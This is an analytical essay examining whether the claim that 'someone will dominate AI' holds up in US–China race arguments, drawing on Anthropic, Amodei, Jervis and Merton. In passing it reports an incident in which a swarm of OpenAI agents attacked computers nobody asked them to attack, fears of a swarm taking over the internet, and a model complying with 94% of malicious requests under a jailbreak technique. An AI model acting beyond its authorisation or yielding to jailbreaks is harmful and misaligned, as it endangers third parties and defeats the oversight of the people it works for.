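# The inevitability premise in the argument that a democracy must lead in advanced AI

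## What the claim says and what it assumes

Many politicians, AI companies and strategists hold that a democracy must lead in advanced artificial intelligence, because otherwise an authoritarian state will dominate it. The democracy they mean is nearly always the United States, and the authoritarian state nearly always China. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, states the claim plainly in its policy paper *2028* (2026): "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment."

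People had talked of an "AI race" with China for years, but it was unclear whether they meant anything beyond ordinary economic competition. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis in 2025, dates the change to 2024. In June of that year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published *Situational Awareness*, which predicted that superintelligence would bring "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the survival of the free world would be at stake. A month later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in the Washington Post that the choice was between an AI whose benefits the United States and its allies spread and an AI that authoritarian governments use to cement their power. "There is no third option," he wrote (quoted in Fortune, 2024). According to The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch*, he has since presented the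 same choice to Congress. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a similar claim from President Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

### The argument in steps

Statements as short as these leave most of the reasoning out. Written in full, it goes roughly like this:

1. Advanced AI can give one state dominance over all the others.
2. Some state will gain that dominance, whatever a democracy does.
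3. The only candidates are a democracy and an authoritarian state.
4. Dominance by the authoritarian state would be worse.
5. So a democracy should seek the lead.

Step 4 is open to dispute. Rendall and colleagues warn, for instance, that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator inside the United States. But even if authoritarian dominance would be worse than democratic dominance, the argument still depends on step 2, the inevitability premise. Step 4 compares only two outcomes, so it settles what a democracy should do only if no other outcome is available. If a world in which no state dominates is achievable, a democracy also has to compare that world with its own dominance and the risks of trying for it.

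The argument also has smaller gaps. Step 3 leaves out companies, small groups within a government, and AI systems themselves. Rendall and colleagues think a superintelligence outside human control could end up at the top of the hierarchy that states were competing to lead. The move to step 5 assumes that seeking the lead improves the democracy's chances enough to justify the danger. Rendall and colleagues note that at most one party could win such a race, and nothing guarantees that it would be the United States.

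Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the argument differently. They find four assumptions behind it: that someone can build very powerful AI soon, that sole control of it brings decisive superiority, that a nation's security and prosperity depend on who has that superiority, and that some other actor is racing or is likely to. They frame the argument in terms of national self-interest, so they don't need to rank democracies above autocracies. Their assumption about the rival is also weaker than step 2, because it requires only that a rival is racing or is likely to as things stand, not that it will race whatever anyone else does.

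Mateusz distinguishes two positions among advocates. Some hold that the United States should race even if doing so provokes China into racing too. More often, he observes, they say that China would race anyway. Only the second position relies on the inevitability premise. The premise is appealing because, if China would race anyway, provoking it does no harm. An advocate who gives up the premise can still recommend seeking the lead, but has to count the provoked race as a harm and show that the lead is worth it.

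### A lead is not dominance

The steps about danger concern dominance, but the conclusion is only about having a lead, which is different. Much of the argument's persuasiveness comes from switching between the two without notice.

A country has a **lead** when its AI is more capable than any rival's. A lead can be small, temporary and without political effect. Anthropic estimates that American systems are at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and hopes that tighter policy could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It divides the competition into four fronts: how capable the models are, how widely a country's own firms and agencies adopt them, how much of the world runs on them, and how well a society holds together through the economic upheaval. It ranks model capability highest but allows that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster, so a country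 can lead on one front while trailing on another. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks anyone who says that a country must lead, "Lead on which capabilities, by how much, and for how long?"

**Dominance** is power over other states that they cannot resist or undo. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term **decisive strategic advantage** for superiority, in technology and other areas, that is large enough to allow complete world domination. Such an advantage is more than a lead but less than dominance, since a lead can fall far short of it and a state that has it might not use it.

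Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the usual argument for how a lead would grow into an advantage of that size. AI that can do most human work would multiply a country's economic output and research, and the resulting economic and technological superiority would then turn into military superiority. In an essay of June 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, imagined a data centre holding the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million each working on military strategy, making drones and weapons research, among other tasks. He wrote that a nation three years behind such a power could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines of the Second World War. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the further view that the leading state's position would become permanent if it used its advantage to neutralise its opponents.

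The gap in Amodei's comparison with swordsmen is three years, but the lead his company, Anthropic, hopes for in its paper is 12 to 24 months. The comparison could still hold, since Anthropic expects progress to accelerate, and a year's lead may mean far more in 2028 than it does now. But someone who accepts both figures still has to explain how the shorter lead would become dominance.

**AGI**, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches capable people at most cognitive work. **Superintelligence** is AI that far exceeds them; Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far ahead of humans as humans are of frogs or fieldmice. Definitions of AGI vary, which is one reason some writers say it has already arrived while others expect it in a decade or more. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, for example, reserve the term for systems at least as good as the most competent humans in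 *every* cognitive domain. Whatever the label, the AI that matters for the argument about dominance is the kind that would be powerful enough to give a decisive strategic advantage, if any kind would.

Anthropic dislikes the word "race" because it falsely suggests a finish line after which one side has conclusively won, and prefers to speak of an ongoing contest for advantage. This correction is sensible, but it weakens the argument in steps. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, nobody speaks of a GDP race, because there is no point at which a country has won it, and falling behind is much less frightening when one can catch up later. Anthropic can still warn, as it does, that a Chinese lead would shape international norms and shift the military balance. But it then needs another reason to think that a democracy that fell behind could not recover.

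### Three claims inside the premise

The inevitability premise sounds like one claim. It contains at least three:

- Someone will build the technology.
- Someone will dominate through it.
- The rival will press on, whatever the democracy does.

Each of these claims can be true while another is false. The United States built nuclear weapons first and was well ahead of the Soviet Union in the 1950s, yet, as Mateusz notes, it never launched a first strike on Moscow. No state came to dominate the world through nuclear weapons. AI may turn out differently, and the example shows only that we can't infer that someone will dominate through a technology from the fact that someone will build it.

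A country could also come to dominate without a determined rival. Suppose the Chinese government wants AI for factories, hospitals and the army but doesn't try to build superintelligence. An American project builds it anyway, giving the United States a decisive strategic advantage, which it uses. In this case someone builds the technology and someone dominates, but the claim that the rival would press on was never true.

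The rival could also press on without either side reaching its goal. Mateusz considers a future in which AI research reaches a plateau, so that two governments could spend heavily for years and neither would gain what it was after. A plateau looks less likely now than when he wrote, because Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026 that progress had sped up drastically since the summer. In a less comfortable version, both governments press on and succeed at about the same time, and each is strong enough to deter the other, so neither dominates even though the rival was determined.

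The three claims should be kept separate because people offer evidence for one and treat it as evidence for all three. A 2020 survey, cited by Rendall and colleagues, found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. That is decent evidence that someone will build it, but not that one state will dominate. A crowded field may even make it harder for one state to get far enough ahead. The count also isn't evidence of how the Chinese government would respond to American restraint, since many of those programmes may have had nothing to do with governments.

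Even some people who have argued for American leadership in AI question the claim that someone will build superintelligence. In 2023 Alexandr Wang, then the head of a data company, said the United States had to "move fastest on the technology". He is now chief AI officer at Meta, and Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that he wants the industry to stop treating superintelligence as a given and safety as the only open question. He has also said that superintelligence "is arriving", so he seems to think it is close but that people could still choose not to build it.

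### What "don't" means

In conversation the premise usually takes the form "if we don't, they will". But don't do what?

Sometimes the claim is about whether powerful AI gets built at all. Thorbecke, in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, a column for Bloomberg Opinion, describes an "inevitability rhetoric" on which someone else, probably China, will build powerful AI systems if Silicon Valley doesn't build them first. Amodei makes a similar claim when he writes that not building the technology may simply place AI "in the hands of authoritarian powers". This version is hard to deny. China already has nearly 1,000 large language models, by Thorbecke's count, and its companies would be unlikely to stop if American ones did. But the claim answers a proposal that almost nobody in this debate makes, which is that democracies give up AI altogether.

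Sometimes the claim is that a democracy must lead. A democracy that doesn't lead may still have excellent AI and be level with its rival, a few months behind, or ahead in some areas and behind in others. In Anthropic's bad scenario for 2028, for example, Chinese models are still a few months behind American ones, and the harm comes from near-parity combined with faster adoption. It is reasonable to worry about that scenario, but no country in it dominates another, at least not yet.

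Sometimes the answer is *dominate*, which is the meaning that steps 1 to 4 require. "If we don't dominate, they will" is by far the strongest of the three claims, because it rules out every arrangement in which neither side has power that the other cannot resist, including the current one between the United States and China.

A person can accept one of these sentences and reject another. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues, and he wants democracies to keep enough technological, economic and military strength to deter attack. Yet he finds the grave danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". His position is close to **holding back**, which means building and using AI without making superiority over a rival an aim of policy. **Seeking the lead** means making superiority an aim, by speeding up one's own AI, slowing the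 rival's, or both. By this definition, Amodei's call to slow down is still compatible with seeking the lead. He wants companies to take more time over safety in a way that preserves the American lead, and he continues to support denying China advanced chips.

Not everyone who seeks the lead wants dominance. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, argues that the United States should build a lead over China and use it to prioritize safety, according to GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*. This is a separate argument for the same policy. It could hold even if no one was ever going to dominate, so it does not support the inevitability premise.

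The argument goes wrong when an advocate defends an easy claim but draws a conclusion that depends on a harder one. "If we stop building AI, China will carry on" is true. But "If we stop trying to be superior, China will dominate us" needs its own evidence about what China would do and what a Chinese lead would allow it to do.

### How the premise can make itself true

"One of us will dominate" is true if either side comes to dominate, so the democracy can make it true by itself. For example, two neighbours share an open field that neither wants to fence. One of them becomes convinced that somebody will fence it sooner or later, decides that it had better be him, and puts up the fence. His prediction has come true, but he has learned nothing about whether his neighbour would ever have fenced the field.

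The United States could be in the position of the man with the fence. Suppose it seeks superiority because it believes some state is bound to dominate, and it succeeds. The prediction has then come true only because the United States acted on it. To justify the attempt, it would also have to be true that the rival would have gone on to dominate if the United States had held back. The claim "either we will or they will" does not establish this if it is true only because of the speaker's own plans.

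The premise could also come true through the rival's own actions. If the United States makes a visible bid for superiority, the Chinese government may conclude that it has to make one too, an example of what political scientists call a security dilemma. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Mateusz writes that adopting this advice might trigger the race the commission believed it was responding to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise describe a possible self-fulfilling prophecy, a belief that is false when people first hold it but leads them to act in ways that make it true. The rival might even win, in which case the democracy would have helped bring about the outcome it most feared.

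None of this shows that the premise is false. The Chinese government might seek dominance whatever the United States did, in which case the belief was correct from the start and acting on it did not make it true. But this case would look much the same as one in which acting on the belief did make it true, since in both cases two states race and perhaps one of them wins. To tell them apart, we would have to know whether the rival would have been less likely to seek dominance if the democracy had held back.

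## The case that someone will lead whatever a democracy does

Advocates of seeking the lead argue that restraint by a democracy would change little. One of the earliest statements of the case is "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he expected AGI to speed up AI research so much that superintelligence would follow about a year later and bring a decisive advantage. On that timetable, a country that falls a year behind may never get the chance to catch up. Aschenbrenner thought that China was still competitive, and that if it reached superintelligence first, it might set up a stable totalitarian regime over the whole world.

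The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race". 80,000 Hours reports in *China's AI runs on American chips* that David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, has put the American lead at only six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". The most careful versions of the case come from Amodei and Anthropic, in essays and papers from 2026. Their reasons differ in strength and support different parts of the inevitability premise.

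### Too many builders to stop

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that humanity was entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable" (quoted in Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). He meant that the technology was coming regardless. He thought disaster was plausible but avoidable, as Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes* makes clear. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in his critical commentary *On The Adolescence of Technology*, reads him as saying outright that others will go ahead whatever Anthropic does.

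The reasoning behind this is partly scientific. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei points to the scaling laws, the consistent pattern in which AI systems become more capable as developers use more computing power. These laws have held for over a decade, and he thinks another year or two of them would probably be enough to produce his "country of geniuses in a datacenter". If that is right, powerful AI doesn't depend on a secret that one laboratory could decide to keep, and anyone with enough chips, money and skilled people could develop it the same way.

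Financial incentives also support the case that someone will lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and has been boasting of a possible market of $30 trillion. But he concludes that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable," because regulation shapes what companies find profitable, and the present race among a handful of lightly regulated firms is a product of policy. That seems right about the American half of the race, but it is a weaker reply to someone worried about China, since American regulation doesn't bind Chinese companies.

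Anthropic describes China as the only country besides the United States with well-resourced, highly talented laboratories trying to build frontier AI. So although researchers in dozens of countries work on AI, only these two countries are competing for dominance, and China depends on American help. 80,000 Hours estimates that the best Chinese models are about six months behind the best American ones, even though the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, and argues that China could not keep up without this help. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls it "drafting", after the way a cyclist rides close behind the leader to face less wind. Chinese laboratories train on the outputs of American models (a practice called distillation), copy methods that American companies have already shown to work, and obtain American chips. ChinaTalk estimates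 that China is now six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting.

A rival thirteen months behind is still competing, so these figures don't refute the claim that someone will build the technology. But they count against the common assumption that a rival moves at the same speed whatever the leader does.

### A rival with reasons of its own

Another reason to expect China to keep developing advanced AI is that, according to Anthropic, the Chinese Communist Party wants the country to be the leading AI power for reasons unrelated to American AI policy. The party has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and some of the programmes predate the export controls. It uses AI to censor speech, to monitor and control ethnic minorities, and to hack foreign companies and governments. In Xinjiang, security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric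 records and monitoring of communications on a scale that human officers alone could not have managed.

The strongest part of this case is the point about repression. Anthropic observes that authoritarian rule has always needed large numbers of people to carry it out, and that powerful AI may remove that need. A government that wants to use AI to control its citizens will still want to whether the United States slows down, speeds up or gives up on AI altogether.

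However, a government could build AI for surveillance at home without wanting to dominate other states. Anthropic relies on military evidence to argue for that second motive. People's Liberation Army strategists regard "intelligentization", or building AI into their forces, as the way to catch up with the American military and eventually surpass it. The army is already buying Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. This is better evidence of rivalry than the surveillance is, but it is harder to interpret, because the goals of an army that measures itself against the American military depend partly on what that military does.

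Anthropic treats China's will to lead as fixed, but thinks American policy will largely determine whether China can act on it. Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce about 4% of Nvidia's total processing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027, according to an analysis that Anthropic cites. Anthropic's bad scenario for 2028 comes about because Washington leaves open loopholes that let smugglers get chips into China, let Chinese firms rent American chips in data centres in Southeast Asia, and allow distillation to continue. In its good scenario, Washington closes these loopholes.

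Anthropic, one of the premise's best-known defenders, believes that China will keep trying to dominate but that the United States can keep it from succeeding. It therefore doesn't see Chinese dominance as the default outcome. This position is more modest than "if we don't dominate, they will" and easier to defend, but it lacks some of the fatalism that makes the slogan persuasive. If chip policy can change how far China gets, we have to ask which other policies might also change the outcome.

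### Restraint is hard to check

Advocates of seeking the lead doubt that anyone could tell whether the Chinese government was keeping a promise to hold back, even if it made one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei includes an agreement with authoritarian governments among his aims, but only "to the extent this is possible, while taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance."

Compliance with a limit on AI development would be hard to verify. Amodei suggests a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI systems help to build better AI systems, modelled on SALT, the Cold War arms limitation talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. The New Indian Express opinion piece *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that SALT capped missiles, which satellites can count. From outside, a data centre where an AI system is training its successor looks just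 like one where it is answering users' questions. Inspectors could count chips or electricity instead, but Amodei concedes that companies may be able to game limits on such inputs.

His plan for American companies shows how much access real checking might take. He wants each company to admit a permanent team of outside evaluators, who would have access like an employee's and examine the training process as well as the finished models. Anthropic has committed to this. It is hard to imagine either government letting the other's inspectors into its leading laboratories on those terms.

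Anthropic's evidence about smuggling includes a case in which federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. If that much restricted hardware can cross a border, an inspector who relied on a declared list of chips could miss a lot. But the prosecutors found out about the servers, and a secret project large enough to overtake the United States would presumably need a great many of them.

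The difficulty of checking compliance is a reason to doubt that an agreement would hold, but it isn't evidence about whether the Chinese government would want to break one. Advocates give this difficulty so much weight because they think a mistake would do serious harm.

### The price of misplaced trust

Racing unnecessarily would waste money and create some avoidable risks, but if the United States holds back and its rival comes to dominate, it may never get a second chance. Amodei worries that powerful AI could make autocratic repression permanent. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter", a remark that The New Indian Express reports alongside Trump's.

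This is the strongest of the four reasons, and it doesn't need anything to be inevitable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an unnecessary race does 1 unit of harm and domination by the rival does 100. If the rival has only a one in ten chance of dominating a democracy that holds back, the expected harm of holding back is 10. Racing looks better, even though the rival probably would not have dominated. An advocate who reasons this way can admit that the inevitability premise is false.

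But the calculation assumes that racing works and is nearly safe. Suppose instead that racing leaves a one in twenty chance of domination by the rival and adds a one in twenty chance that humans lose control of AI systems, which we may count as equally bad. Each of those chances adds an expected loss of 5, so the expected loss from racing is now 11 in all, and holding back is slightly better. These numbers are made up, but small changes to them reverse the conclusion, so an enormous possible loss on one side can't decide the question when there is an enormous possible loss on the other side too.

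People inside the leading companies take that second loss seriously. In a September 2026 post reproduced in RedState's *Trump* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He didn't say how much of that danger comes from racing. If even a modest part does, the case for racing depends more on the premise than the argument from misplaced trust suggests, because a merely possible Chinese bid for dominance would no longer justify the race.

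### A lead as time for safety

Advocates respond to this worry by saying that a large lead makes the race less dangerous, because the leader can give up some of it to work on safety. Aschenbrenner held in 2024 that safety would need a healthy lead, and Anthropic has since developed the idea furthest.

Anthropic argues that when two sides are level, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A lead of 12 to 24 months would relieve that pressure. If an American company made a large advance in 2028, Chinese companies would have nothing similar until 2029 or 2030, and democracies could settle rules in the meantime. Anthropic adds that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead.

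It also matters to Anthropic who leads. As of 2025, only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. When an American government centre tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 model using a common technique for getting round safeguards, the model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. This is a large gap in protection against misuse, but it is weaker evidence about whether a developer can keep control of its own systems. Amodei's September essay centres on an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack, and he says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

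In the same essay, Amodei frames the safety argument in terms of the length of the lead, which limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves. If they slow by more than that, he writes in a passage Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead". He would like "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. With China six or seven months behind, the present lead is too short for that, so he wants to widen it.

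ChinaTalk argues that this arithmetic is too pessimistic because it treats Chinese progress as independent of American progress. Suppose that American companies keep each new model to themselves for an extra six months while they test it. Chinese laboratories would then have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, so the true gap would stay about the same and might even grow. Direct limits on American companies' computing power would reduce the American lead more. The loss would still be limited, because each step up in capability takes a multiple of the computing power that the last one took. If the multiple were ten, for instance, a company that gave up half its chips would lose less than a third of a step. ChinaTalk expects such limits to use up a chunk of the American lead but probably not all of it, and concludes that the United States could regulate without necessarily needing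 an agreement with China.

### Whether the safety argument needs the premise

The argument requires a rival who is likely to keep developing advanced AI for the length of the slowdown, say a year or two. If the Chinese government would stop as soon as the United States did, the United States could slow down for as long as it liked without any lead. The argument doesn't require that the rival would continue whatever happened. Like Buchanan's similar case for a lead, it also doesn't require that anyone will dominate.

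The full-strength premise works against the safety argument. A lead makes the world safer only if the leader at some point uses it to take more time over safety. Someone who believes that one side must dominate, and that the margin is a matter of months, will see each month of testing as a month's less protection against the worst outcome. Sacks's remark that every month counts follows naturally from that belief, and on that view no month can be spared for safety.

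This seems to be happening already. Several people in Washington told Qian that the United States should get further ahead so that it could be comfortable slowing down. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. American models had stayed ahead in evaluation after evaluation over the previous year, yet people kept saying China was about to catch up. Qian attributes this more to anxiety than to measurement. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a standing objection to any regulation of the pace of AI development.

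An advocate could address the difficulty by naming a figure in advance. Anthropic's 12 to 24 months is a start, but Anthropic presents it as a lead to secure and then extend, and in its good scenario the lead is still growing in 2028. Anthropic doesn't say at what point the United States should begin to use the time the lead provides.

How a country gets the lead also affects safety. Export controls widen the gap by slowing the rival, so they need not rush American development. Qian notes that the other obvious method is to push American AI forward, including through recursive self-improvement. Amodei fears that this process could move beyond human understanding and control. Gaining a lead this way might reduce safety more than having the lead could later improve it.

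### Is there a finish line?

Those who hold the premise disagree about what leading would achieve. Trump speaks as though one side will win a prize. Anthropic, which denies that there is a finish line, expects a lead to reinforce itself because better AI would make the United States a more attractive partner, more partners would mean a larger market and more influence over rules, and the best scientists would go where the best work is. Amodei adds a time limit, calling the next three to five years the window in which AI matters most geopolitically in his September essay, according to Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026).

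These pictures call for different policies. If the finish line is a few years away, a country should hardly ever slow down. An open-ended contest leaves more room for pauses and recoveries, but the leader can never relax. Amodei's window falls between the two, and he would need to explain why the danger should ease once the window closes. Perhaps the early leader would be beyond challenge by then, but that would make the end of the window a finish line.

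They also don't all want the same end state. In his June essay, Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that share chips and deny them to adversaries. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, and other countries could join if they met the coalition's standards, including rejecting AI-powered repression. "Ideally, the entire world would eventually join," he writes, in which case no single state would need to dominate. But the coalition would aim to "contain and outcompete" any regimes that refused, and those regimes might see little difference between this and dominance.

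### The exchange over slowing down

In January Amodei wanted democracies to move carefully but fast enough to outpace autocracies. On 12 September 2026 he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. He had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the OpenAI incident had shown him what a swarm of agents might do. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

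He keeps a good deal of the premise. He still thinks that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger", and he expects Chinese projects to continue at full speed if democracies slow down alone. But he no longer concludes from these beliefs that democracies should move at maximum speed, and he no longer treats China's course as wholly fixed. The last of his three steps is coordination with authoritarian governments. The New Indian Express describes the four levels he has in mind for China, which range from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. He would have no reason to include the higher levels if he were certain that China would press on whatever others did.

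Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed with him, but Trump did not. Speaking to reporters in Ireland the next day, Trump said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) reports that he also thought winning would help deal with the risks. On 14 September he wrote on Truth Social that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China, and that the one guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, accepted that AI needed some safety measures but didn't want the country to lose its edge.

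Trump and Amodei agree that the United States leads and must go on leading. Amodei thinks the lead makes it possible to slow down, while Trump thinks slowing down would throw the lead away. Both accept some version of the inevitability premise, so it can't settle their disagreement. They differ over how dangerous the technology is, and over whether it is better to keep a few months' advantage or use it to slow down.

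The Chinese government objected to the essay's call to curb China's AI development, the part Trump would have liked. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, complaining of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state-run Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reports a sharper criticism from the Chinese technology commentator Xiang Ligang, who finds it contradictory to try to hold China back while saying that slowing AI worldwide needs China's cooperation. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because governments often put pressure on a rival in order to bargain with it, and Anthropic thinks the United States would bargain best from far ahead. But the plan works only if the Chinese government responds to the pressure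 by bargaining, and an official rebuke two days after the essay is weak evidence of whether it will.

In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned to principles for AI legislation and to what Anthropic would do voluntarily. He still assumed "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI", but he emphasized that the size of the risks depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. In January he had similarly called pessimists' belief that doom is inevitable both false and self-fulfilling. He has not considered whether the belief that others will go ahead regardless is also false or self-fulfilling.

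Anthropic's strategy is a "race to the top", in which a successful company adopts careful practices and its competitors copy them to win over staff and customers. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, published on 2 December, Mowshowitz objects that by building ever more powerful AI to set this example, Anthropic also leads others to race towards superintelligence. He notes that Amodei's November essay admits a company can run the race to the top from second place, or from joint first. Amodei was writing about companies that compete for the same recruits, and governments may not copy one another so readily. But if good practices can spread from a company that isn't in front, then, at least among companies, one of the benefits that advocates expect from a lead doesn't require one.

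## The case that seeking the lead helps to make the race

Advocates of seeking the lead treat China's ambition as something American policy has to respond to. Their critics think American policy is one of its causes. On the critics' account, a race comes about roughly like this:

1. American leaders and companies declare that whoever wins in AI will dominate, and Washington adopts policies meant to win.
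2. The Chinese government reads the declaration and the policies as a threat.
3. It speeds up its own AI work so as not to end up at America's mercy.
4. Americans take the speeding up as proof that China was racing all along, and press harder.

The process could stop at any point. Chinese leaders might dismiss the talk as rhetoric for American voters, or believe it but lack the chips to respond. Americans might recognise that China was reacting to them. So a lot of race talk in Washington, which is the easiest part to document, isn't enough to show that seeking the lead helped to make the race.

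### Beliefs that produce their own evidence

The sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in a 1948 essay. In his best-known example, a rumour spreads that a sound bank can't pay its depositors, they rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because no bank keeps all its deposits in cash. Merton also gave the example of two governments that think war is inevitable and answer each other's precautions with more precautions until they are fighting.

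Merton worried that someone who believed the rumour could point to the bank's closed doors and claim to have been right from the beginning. He called this a "reign of error", because events seem to confirm a mistaken belief. Essays from Cambridge University's AI & Geopolitics Project apply the idea to AI. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, the contributors think it matters less whether the arms-race framing is accurate than that it can become self-fulfilling.

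But the bank example also gives advocates a good reply. Once the queue is long enough, the bank will fail, and a depositor who stays at home because the rumour was false will lose his savings. Similarly, a belief that helped to start a race may be correct once the race is running. If the Chinese government is now seeking dominance, learning that better policy in 2022 might have prevented this hardly helps a democracy.

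This reply justifies self-protection, but it doesn't show that joining the run is the only way to get it. Merton pointed out that American bank failures became rare after the federal government began to insure deposits, since people no longer gained anything by withdrawing their money first. Nobody has built an equivalent for AI, but someone who thinks the race is on can still want one. The reply also assumes that the race is on, which advocates have to establish separately.

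Critics who say American race talk helped to create the race need to show that China would have acted differently without it, and the dates make that harder. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the race story, traces American fears to a 2017 plan by China's State Council to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American companies and defence contractors began to warn of a race in response. If the story starts in 2017, China arguably declared the race first.

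Critics can answer that wanting to be a world leader in an industry isn't the same as wanting power over other countries, and that Americans treated the first as if it were the second. That is a fair point about the plan's stated goal, but it suggests that each government has been reading the other's plans as threats for years. If so, it may not matter much who started it.

### Rivals who arm from fear

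Merton's process depends on someone being mistaken. In "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis described a problem that can arise even when no one is mistaken or wants to conquer anyone else. A state that can't be sure of its neighbours' intentions arms to protect itself. Its neighbours can't be sure of its intentions either, so they arm too, and everyone ends up less safe.

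Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. AI makes that distinction very hard to draw, since a model that can find security holes in a country's own networks can also find them in a rival's. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are often wrong, so rivals will probably disagree about who is ahead. It is less clear whether AI makes attacking easier. Some analysts fear that it could locate a country's submarines and mobile missile launchers, but James Fearon, another political scientist, thinks countermeasures could thwart even a superintelligence. The fear alone may be enough to worsen the dilemma, because governments prepare for what they think a rival might be able to do.

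Some rivals are driven by ambition rather than fear. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis compared two models of conflict. In the **spiral model**, the rival arms because it feels threatened, so threats make it arm faster and reassurance can calm it. In the **deterrence model**, the rival wants to expand and takes concessions as a sign of weakness, which encourages it to go further, so only firmness will stop it. The right policy for one kind of rival is therefore dangerous with the other.

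Jervis also explained why governments confuse the two. Leaders who know they mean no harm tend to assume their rival knows it too. When the rival arms anyway, they can't think of an innocent reason, so they conclude that the rival must be aggressive. An American official who believes that an American lead would be good for the world could easily make this mistake about China.

A frightened Chinese government and an ambitious one would do many of the same things, such as buying chips, training larger models and putting AI into the army. The difference should appear when pressure eases, because a frightened government would then slow down. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, and they take this as a sign that the United States hasn't consistently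 raced either. But the loosening is a poor test of China's motives. The administration that loosened the controls had also published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance, so a frightened government would have had little reason to relax.

A government is likely to have both motives. The Chinese Communist Party's use of AI to control its own population, which Anthropic emphasises, has little to do with fear of the United States, but its drive to make advanced chips at home may have a lot to do with that fear. The question is therefore how much of the Chinese effort would disappear if China had less to fear, and whether the remainder would still amount to a bid for dominance.

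### From Washington to Beijing

In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, an essay for Palladium magazine, Werner (2024) describes how the spiral could work in AI. To persuade officials in Washington, American companies warn that whoever leads in AI will control everything else, but officials in Beijing can hear the warning too. If Chinese leaders believe that a country left behind faces permanent subjugation, their logical responses are to try to catch up or to try to stop AI development altogether by disrupting the supply of advanced chips, many of which come from Taiwan.

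The loop could end in an attack on the chip supply and a war over Taiwan, as well as in a faster race. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a similar "snowball effect", in which harsher American measures lead a cornered China to look for leverage, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* also warns that the American approach could set off a conflict.

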